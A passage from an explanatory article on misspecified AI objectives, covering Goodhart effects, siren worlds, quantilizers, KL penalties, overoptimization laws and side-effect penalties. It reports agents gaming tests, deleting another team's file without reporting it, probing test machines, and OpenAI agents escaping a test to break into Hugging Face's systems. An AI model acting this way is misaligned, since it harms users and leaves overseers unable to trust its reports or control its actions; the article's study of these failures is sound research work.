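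OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, combines the two ideas. Since a reorganisation in October 2026, it has said that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. Instructions are therefore evidence of what people value, and other evidence can sometimes outweigh them. If Ben asks for a week of bacon breakfasts, a model should normally plan them, even if he once mentioned wanting to be slim. Models must do this within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. OpenAI sets those boundaries itself, which falls short of the negotiated agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

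## Why the highest-scoring future can be a disaster

Suppose a planner has inferred a utility function for Ana's town and looks for the plan with the highest score. The function will be wrong in places. A catastrophically good result is an outcome that scores extremely well on a misspecified objective but is disastrous by the standard the objective was meant to capture. Disappointment is a milder failure, in which the winning plan is worse than its score suggests but still better than most of the others. An inaccurate objective nearly always leads to disappointment, but inaccuracy alone is not enough to cause a disaster.

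### Why winners disappoint

Suppose the planner scores 1,000 plans. Their true values have a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and each score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The top score will be about 46. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a high score, so the winning plan is worth about 23. Without the errors, the town would get the best plan in the set, worth about 32, but the chance that the winner is worse than an average plan is only about one in a thousand. Scoring more plans still helps. With a million plans, the top score will be about 69 and the winner's true value about 34.

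Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The effect is worse when some options are harder to judge than others. In one example, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2. Five other actions lose $20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time. If she knows how unreliable each estimate is, she can correct for this by discounting the unreliable ones more.

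The town would do much worse if the errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. For example, the chance of an error larger than a given size might fall only to a quarter when that size doubles. A plan that scores 100 would then almost certainly be an ordinary plan with a huge error, and its expected true value would be about 3. For a plan that scores 1,000, the expected true value would be about 0.3, because beyond a certain point it falls as the score rises.

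Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general for errors that are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does. As the required score rises, the average true value of the plans that reach it falls back to the average of all plans. If the errors have very light tails and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the average true value rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which developers use to score chatbots' answers. Most of the tests suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. They caution that future reward models may differ, and that error and value are probably not independent in practice.

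Even the heavy-tailed case leaves the town with an average plan. A disaster requires that raising the score lowers the true value.

### Objectives that leave something out

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote. Programmers paid this way have a reason to pad their programs, which takes time away from useful work.

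*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off. A person values several features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the features draw on shared resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each feature has a lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective will be at its lowest level. Otherwise the machine could lower that feature a little further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

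The planner who never asked Ana about the old trees by the river could make this mistake. Suppose the score counts only housing, while residents care equally about housing and the riverside. An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, supplies the numbers. If x is the level of housing and y the level of the riverside, the town can afford any combination with

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

and the true value is x + y.

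| State of the town | Housing (the score) | Riverside | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best possible | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Highest score, if the riverside can't fall below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Highest score, if it can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The score and the true value rise together at first. The town has unused resources, so it can raise housing to 3.58 without touching the riverside, which lifts the true value to 6.58. After that, adding housing makes the riverside worse. Between the last two rows, the town gains 0.07 in housing and loses 10 in riverside value, perhaps because the bare banks now flood. A human planner would probably stop long before this, but a machine that maximises the score would keep adding housing as long as the score rose.

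Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, for any level of value, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level, and some omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, choosing the features more cleverly doesn't help as long as the objective leaves something out. They illustrate this with a simulated system that ranks posts for users, where four things matter: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community wellbeing. The total value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two the objective included.

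Neth, a philosopher, thinks these conditions are too weak because they don't show that optimisation will make things worse. For example, if the town starts with 2 of each good and the riverside can't fall below 0, maximising housing raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. Neth also thinks the conditions are too strong because they rule out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although the same failure can happen with such a function.

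Neth's condition is instead that, for at least one omitted feature, every possible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, a machine that fully maximises the score will leave people worse off than they are now. To check it, we can ask whether any amount of housing would make up for losing the riverside completely. Residents might disagree about that, but nobody would give up the oxygen in the air for any amount of housing. Neth also points out that these results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so an objective that leaves out something vital could still do good for years.

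### Mistaking means for ends

An objective can also fail by rewarding the wrong things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a slight confusion between what people want and the steps towards it can be enough. Their simplest example has three situations, which could describe an AI therapist:

| Situation | True daily reward | Learned daily reward |
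|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a patient | 0 | 0 |
| Treating the patient | −1 | 1 |
| Curing the patient | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the therapist waits 100 days on average for a patient, treats her for a day and cures her the next. Each cycle takes 102 days on average and earns a true reward of 19, or about 0.19 a day. Under the learned function it earns 21, or about 0.21 a day. But a therapist that keeps treating the same patient without curing her earns 1 a day under the learned function, so a machine maximising that function will do this forever. The true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible in this example.

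Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion produces this result if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to. More generally, they expect trouble when the most rewarding situations can't be repeated often but some unrewarding step towards them can be. Learned reward functions are prone to this confusion because people judge a situation partly by what they expect it to lead to, as with the car approaching the brick wall.

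A real case occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a ladder to fetch a key. A program trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function rewarded being close to the key. This did no harm outside the game. The proof covers only the three-situation example. A company that noticed its AI therapist never cured anyone would presumably fix the problem, but the therapist might then get stuck on some other step.

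### How much an objective has to contain

Each of these mistakes is easy to correct once someone notices it. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable machine could find too many of them for designers to rule out in advance.

One definition of catastrophe compares the results of two machines. The first knows nothing about the world or what people want. An untrained robot like this would probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is extremely capable but pursues a random objective, so it might rearrange the whole world in a way that nobody wants. A catastrophe is any outcome worse than some threshold set between these two results.

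Their main theorem gives the least information about people's wishes that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits of information ≥ D / a

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety threshold and roughly what a random objective achieves. The number a is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the most attainable future. Dividing by a matters because the designer doesn't know which futures will be possible, so the objective has to identify many safe ones.

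The size of this requirement depends heavily on how rare safe futures are. Suppose, in the simplest version, that every future is either safe or unsafe and 1% are safe. The designer wants at least a 50% chance of a safe result, and each future has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then 2.3 bits, so the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitively large because they think that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

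The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one future reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like that, as De Font-Reaulx's inference about Macron's cousin and scorpions illustrates. A second version of the theorem allows perfect inference within groups of similar futures but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably remain very large. But this version still excludes much of what people can infer about each other.

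Both versions assume that the objective depends only on outcomes, that designers fix it before the machine learns about its surroundings, and that the machine then finds the best possible plan. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that people might have to specify less at the start if they could correct the objective as they go. The result is therefore a serious warning about giving a very powerful machine a fixed objective and leaving it to run, but a much weaker prediction about systems that people keep correcting.

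### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Instead of writing an objective, people could try inspecting whole futures and choosing the best. Stuart Armstrong argues that this is dangerous if the search covers every possible future. He imagines an evil AI that can only propose futures for people to inspect, along with an honest plan for bringing each one about. Its best move is to propose a siren world, which looks irresistible but contains horrors hidden in details too complicated for anyone to examine. Such a world might seem strange at first and then more and more profound, as each doubt leads the inspector to a discovery that appears to confirm their deepest values.

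Even without the evil AI, a search through all possible futures would come across any siren world the AI could have designed, because that world is one of those futures. Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, which are optimised to look good to the inspector. They may be terrible even if they hide nothing horrible, because everything in them serves to impress.

The argument rests on four premises:

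1. A future world contains far more than anyone can inspect.
2. Some possible worlds therefore do extremely well on inspection but are terrible in ways that it misses.
3. The search covers all possible worlds and picks the one that does best on inspection.
4. The world that looks best is unlikely to be one of the worlds that are best.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second requires only that the inspection be imperfect. A search for the highest score can select a siren world even if such worlds are very rare. Good worlds may well be far more common, since a siren world needs both the horrors and some way of hiding them. That would make a siren world an unlikely result if we picked at random among acceptable worlds, but a search for the highest score will select one if it outscores everything else examined. Suppose one world in a billion is a siren or marketing world that outscores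 every good one. A search of 1,000 random worlds has a one-in-a-million chance of including one, while a search of a trillion will include about 1,000.

The fourth premise is less obvious, because people in a good world would presumably look happy too. Armstrong compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets whose every action and apparent feeling someone controls. The puppets can show more of whatever signs of happiness the inspector measures, because happy people also spend time on other things. This is like the town's housing and riverside, with visible happiness as the feature that counts. But the premise fails if the inspector gives full marks to any world where people seem content, because the two worlds would then tie.

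Armstrong thinks better inspection can't solve the problem, because any new check becomes part of what the search optimises for. That seems right for checks the search can take into account, but surprise checks can do better. Suppose 10% of the people in a proposed world are suffering, and an inspector examines 50 people picked at random after the search has finished. The chance that none of the 50 is suffering is only 0.5%.

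Surprise checks have limits too. If the inspector keeps rejecting worlds and asking for replacements, about five in every 1,000 worlds like this will pass by luck. The checks also can't reveal suffering the inspector wouldn't recognise, such as that of someone forced to act happy.

### How often current systems exploit their scores

AI systems already exploit gaps between their scores and what people want, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the test's 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Like the town's housing score,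 the agent's goal left out something that people cared about.

The results varied enormously. The table includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
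| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests where models had to find hidden strings of text without breaking the rules. All five models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

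Telling models not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks with different instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to cheat. The kind of cheating also changed, with less searching for answers online and more probing of the computers that ran the test. This fits the worry that blocking one loophole leads a system to another.

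These results are far from the theoretical worst case. The theorems describe machines that find the best possible plan, while these agents mostly took shortcuts on single tasks. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026), AISI also said that, to its knowledge, no model in its reported results had cheated undetected. In Gray Swan's test, one of the most capable models cheated least, so greater ability doesn't always mean more cheating.

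But cheating rates don't measure how much damage an agent does. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their task and used deception.

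Minor cheating may also be a warning sign. InternetUA reports that in an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it could search far more widely for ways to raise its score.

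## Limiting how hard a system optimises

A planner can limit the damage from a flawed utility function by searching less hard for the future that scores highest. Armstrong, who warned about siren worlds, suggested that the planner could pick at random among the futures that seem acceptable, take the first acceptable one she finds, or compare only a few.

### Settling for an acceptable future

Suppose one future in a thousand is acceptable and, as before, one in a billion is a trap that passes inspection and outscores everything else. About one in a million of the futures that pass is then a trap, so that is the risk of picking one of them at random. Taking the first acceptable future carries the same risk, as long as they come up in random order. If the planner instead takes the best-looking of a fixed number of futures, the risk depends on how many she examines:

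| Futures examined | Chance that none is acceptable | Chance that the winner is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | Practically zero | 63% |
| 1 trillion | Practically zero | Almost 100% |

Ten thousand looks like a good number here, but the planner can work that out only if she knows how rare both kinds of future are. Armstrong guessed that it might take a trillion random worlds to find a good one. She also has to decide what counts as acceptable. Setting the bar low means giving up better futures, but raising it increases the share of traps among the futures that pass. If only one future in 100 million passes, a tenth of those that do are traps.

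Armstrong also suggests considering only realistic futures. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the real world lead to about 33 million futures, which are far more likely than 33 million random worlds to include an acceptable one. He adds that none of the decisions may involve switching on a machine that itself optimises for passing the inspection.

Commenters objected that lowering the target for what the planner measures doesn't supply what she doesn't measure. In the town with the housing score, housing and the riverside are both at 3 today, for a true value of 6. If the planner settles for housing of 3.5, the riverside could be anywhere from −10 to 3.1, and the true value averages about 0 if every level is equally likely. This is much worse than doing nothing, but better than the −5.68 from maximising housing, because, as Armstrong replied, the maximum takes resources away from everything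 else.

Choosing at random among plans that real town planners might propose would probably do better, since few of those plans would flood the riverbank. One commenter noticed that favouring plausible futures takes account of people's preferences, because people tend to bring about what they want. In this example, most of the protection comes from the source of the plans and little from the low bar.

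Satisficers, systems that accept any plan above some threshold, have a further problem. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, points out that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to clear the threshold. A machine that maximises its chance of building 100 homes could also go to extremes, for example by making it impossible for residents to cancel the project.

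### Quantilizers

The same announcement introduces a design by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, that specifies where the options come from. Her quantilizer needs a base distribution, a reference set of actions thought to be ordinary and safe, together with their probabilities. It might record how likely a human planner would be to propose each plan. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by their expected utility.
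2. Keep the best ones, until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 0.01, it picks a random plan from the top 1% of what human planners would propose. Suppose p(a) is the base probability of action a. The quantilizer's probability P(a) is p(a)/q for the actions it keeps and 0 for the rest (if an action falls across the cutoff, it gets something in between). No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q. If c(a) is the harm that the utility function overlooks, which can be zero but not negative, then

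expected harm = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

If human planners propose a disastrous plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are disastrous or why.

To see what this costs in usefulness, we can return to the plans whose true values and errors both had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10:

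| q | Average true value of the chosen plan | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the planners) | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 24 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 35 | No limit |

Each further reduction in q adds less value but raises the limit on risk by the same factor. The designer can choose q by dividing the base risk by the highest risk the town will accept, but the base risk is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, she would need a record of about three million plans without a disaster.

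No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A rule that gives some action a probability above p(a)/q breaks the limit if that action is the only harmful one. A rule with the guarantee must therefore keep every action at or below p(a)/q, and it maximises expected utility by giving the highest-utility actions as much probability as this cap allows.

A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method that is almost as good, drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best. This can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of N. Taking the best of 100 plans therefore limits harm as much as q = 0.01 does, and in the example its average true value is 18 instead of 19.

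### Where the guarantee fails

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell whether any particular apple is. But this works only if most of the heap is sound. If one ordinary plan in 100 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a disastrous plan every time. A quantilizer also avoids building a maximiser only if the people whose behaviour it takes as its base rarely build one.

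Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other half bring 1,000 units of hidden benefit. The plans break even on average, but their expected harm, ignoring the benefits, is 500. With q = 0.01, the limit on the quantilizer's expected harm is 500/0.01 = 50,000, which guarantees nothing because no plan can do more than 1,000 units of harm.

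In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves a general version of this. Quantilizing offers the best guarantee if the score can only overrate actions, but if it can overrate and underrate them without limit, copying the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score differed from the real aim. In one, a robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned forwards. A program trained to maximise the score leaned forwards and fell over. Quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations did better at the real aim than the maximisers in all three games. But in two of the games, including a pinball game that was the only one to meet the conditions for the guarantee, they did somewhat worse than a program that copied all the demonstrations.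 Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping game did much better than copying.

The bound weakens quickly when a quantilizer makes repeated choices. If q = 0.01, the probability of a particular pair of choices can rise by a factor of 100 × 100 = 10,000, and after ten choices the factor is 10²⁰. Taylor imagines a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. That program could be a dangerous AI, even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

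One solution is to quantilize once, over complete plans. The factor is then 1/q however many steps the plan has, but the designer needs a base distribution over complete plans, which is much harder to obtain than one over single steps. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) instead assumes that harms add up from step to step, and gives an efficient algorithm for choosing actions under that assumption. The assumption fails for the share-trading program, where all the harm comes from the combination of steps.

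LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the benefits of satisficers and quantilizers probably don't outweigh their drawbacks, because they restrict all of a system's planning, including the harmless parts. It also describes limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan by basing rewards only on results within a short period, so that training doesn't reward preparing elaborate schemes. The report cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this approach, combined with feedback from an overseer, avoided multi-step reward hacking.

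### Penalising distance from the original model

Chatbot developers usually apply a softer limit. They start with a model that already gives reasonable answers and train it to earn a higher score from a reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the original. The training maximises

average score − λ × KL(new model, original model)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the original to give each answer, and average this over the new model's answers. The developers choose λ, the strength of the penalty, and often adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target. The best solution has an exact form:

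new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(score/λ) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives three kinds of answer, one of which exploits a flaw in the reward model:

| Answer | Score | Original | λ = 5 | λ = 2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 89% | 86% | 76% | 34% |
| Better | 1 | 10% | 12% | 14% | 10% |
| Exploits the flaw | 5 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 56% |

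As the penalty weakens, the better answer becomes more common at first and then loses out to the flawed one. Unlike a quantilizer, the KL penalty puts no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could at most double the flawed answer's share, to 2%, however high its score, while a KL penalty with λ = 1 allows that share to rise 56-fold.

### How much optimisation is too much?

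Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when further optimisation starts to do harm. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to score the results.

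The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the curves were close to

gold score = d(a − b × d) when picking the best of n answers

gold score = d(a − b × log d) when training by reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from experiments using the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

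Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had no more benefit than stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

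Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require an explicit score to exploit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, over ten times as many as Gao's, and the smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the greatest achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

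√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

This gives developers a rule for setting the limit, which they would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The formula fitted the experiments closely, though for the smallest reward model a formula with log M instead of the square root of log M did about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and left tests with human judgements for later work. Both sets of experiments use the gold model's scores as the truth, so neither can measure the gap between what people choose and what they want.

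### Rare answers with enormous scores

A small divergence doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because the model can stay close to the original on average and still give a few extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the original.

Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that scores over 1,000, and that this chance falls by three quarters each time that threshold doubles. A new model could give such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. These answers score about 2,000 on average, so the change adds about 20 to the model's average score, with a divergence of 0.08 from the original. The original model has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving an answer that scores over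 a million. If the new model instead gave one of those answers once in 100,000 replies, its average score would also rise by about 20, with a divergence of 0.00015.

The first of these models has made the extreme answers, which may be dangerous, 10,000 times more common. A quantilizer with the same divergence of 0.08 could make them at most 9% more common.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't seem to be this easy to exploit. The researchers searched for text that one of the models would score very highly. If 1% of a system's answers were the highest-scoring text they found, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of over 13. Developers can also rule out this failure by capping the score, although the reward model then can't distinguish between answers above the cap.

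Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. The usual one compares the actions a system takes at each step, but one unusual action can have large consequences. A driver who takes a single wrong turn and then drives normally can end up in the wrong city. Their penalty therefore compares how often the system ends up in each situation and what it does there. It also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence:

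χ² = Σ (new frequency)² / (original frequency) − 1

χ² squares the new frequency, so it heavily penalises making something very rare more common. It is about 100 for both models with extreme answers, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose that under the original behaviour the score has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r with the true reward, where r is positive. Then the true reward improves whenever

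gain in score > σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

For example, if σ is 1 and r is 0.8, a system with a χ² of 1 needs to gain more than 0.6. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result and notes that a system should stay closer to the original behaviour when the correlation is weaker.

In each of several simulated environments designed to study reward hacking, comparing situations led to a higher true reward than comparing actions. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty, and often achieved a higher true reward. Developers have to know r to set that strength from the guarantee. They could estimate r by asking people to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour, but a few thousand cases would probably miss a one-in-a-million disaster.

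### Newer tests of the KL penalty

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows how much a strong KL penalty can reduce a model's usefulness. Researchers trained a language model to write code, with a reward for passing tests. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to make wrong solutions pass by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests, and it did this in 49.8% of its answers. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating but also kept the model from learning much, and its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

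*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an alternative to using a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The method steers training towards regions where small changes to the model have little effect on its reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. It did better than the KL penalty across a range of experiments, and in one it stopped the model from exploiting another language model that was grading its mathematics. This suggests that distance from the original model is only a rough guide to where a reward model can be trusted.

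### Aiming for a target range

The methods so far all start from a score that the system should raise. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that aim for a target instead. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), a user specifies a range of acceptable average results, called an aspiration, for one or more measures. With one measure, the method works roughly like this:

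1. Working backwards from the end, calculate the lowest and highest average total that the agent could achieve from each situation.
2. Check that the user's target lies between the two for the starting situation.
3. Choose an action, or a random mixture of actions, that can still meet the target on average.
4. After seeing what happens, set a new target for the remaining steps that keeps the overall average right, and repeat.

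Suppose a town wants 100 new homes over two years. In the first year it will complete either 30 or 50, with equal probability, depending on the weather. In the second year it can build anything from 0 to 100. Its average two-year total can therefore be anything from 40 to 140, and the target is 60% of the way up that range. The agent keeps this proportion in the second year and plans 60 homes, whatever the weather was. The total will be 90 or 110, which averages 100.

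An agent can usually meet a target in many ways, so it can choose more cautious actions, such as those with more predictable results. But the town gives up any homes it could have built beyond 100. The user also has to set the target carefully. An average of 100 homes could come from an even chance of 0 or 200, unless the user adds a target for how much the results vary. The agent could also build all the homes on the riverbank if no target covers the riverside.

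Critics doubt that avoiding maximisation solves the main problem. An agent whose goal is a fixed number of paperclips may still come into conflict with people who might switch it off. Heitzig replied that the user can ask for a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to make success ever more certain. He also said he had yet to see a formal argument that non-maximising agents are as likely to seek power as maximisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly provides one by extending earlier results about maximisers to other ways of making decisions, including quantilizing. Heitzig considers avoiding maximisation necessary for safety but not sufficient.

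Another objection is that any consistent agent maximises something. This is true only in the trivial sense that any behaviour can be described as maximising some function, as with the reward-seeking explanation of Tom. Heitzig answers that the agent never searches for that function's maximum, and that the dangerous extremes are found through such a search.

Researchers on the same project ran simulations to test when maximising goes wrong, but did not test the aspiration method itself. In one, an agent divided a household's budget among several goods, using inaccurate estimates of how much the household valued each. When the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3, the budget it ranked first was also the best choice on average. When they were wrong by a factor of about 20, the household did better with a budget ranked around 50th out of 1,000 than with the top one. Aiming below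 the maximum helped only when the estimates were very poor, and an agent that doesn't know how wrong its estimates are can't tell from its ranking whether aiming lower would help.

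## Limiting side effects and hedging between utility functions

Quantilizers, KL penalties and target ranges all limit how strongly a system optimizes its score. A town can also protect what the score leaves out without making the planner search less. It can lower each plan's score for the changes the plan causes, or it can keep every utility function that fits the residents' choices and look for a plan that does acceptably under all of them.

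AI agents already cause unwanted changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and computer files. Agents deleted files in 39% of these cases, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Some of the damage was permanent, because a leaked password can't be made secret again.

### Charging for lost options

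A designer could forbid particular changes, but she would have to think of them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty at each step, so that the agent maximises

task reward − β × (distance of the current state from a baseline state)

The number β sets how much side effects matter. One simple measure of distance is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. But this gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, so an agent that has to break one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

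Relative reachability counts lost options instead:

distance = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. R is 0 if the agent can't reach s, and closer to 1 the fewer steps the agent needs. In a simpler version, R is the chance that the agent ever reaches s.

Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each whole or broken. That makes 40 states. If the robot breaks one vase, it can never again reach the 20 states in which that vase is whole, so the simpler version gives a distance of 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses 30 states and the distance is 0.75.

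The penalty can still allow necessary damage. Suppose the agent loses 15 points for breaking something. It will walk round a vase if the detour loses it 1 point, but it will break an egg to make an omelette worth 50. This depends on choosing β well, and Krakovna and colleagues chose it by checking a true performance score that the agent couldn't see. A designer who doesn't know the true objective has no such score. The measure also counts states without weighting them by how much people value them, so an heirloom and a cheap glass count the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback.

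### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of distance:

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How the world was at the start | It stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | How the world would be if it had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | How the world would be if it had skipped only its last action | It ignores harm it has already set in motion |

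Krakovna and colleagues showed the first two failures in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. In one, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would have been irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. With the inaction baseline, the agent often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since it would have broken if the agent had never acted.

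Stepwise inaction avoided both problems, but it can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, skipping only the last action wouldn't have saved it. The agent therefore has to simulate what will happen if it does nothing further, and be penalized for the predicted damage when it acts.

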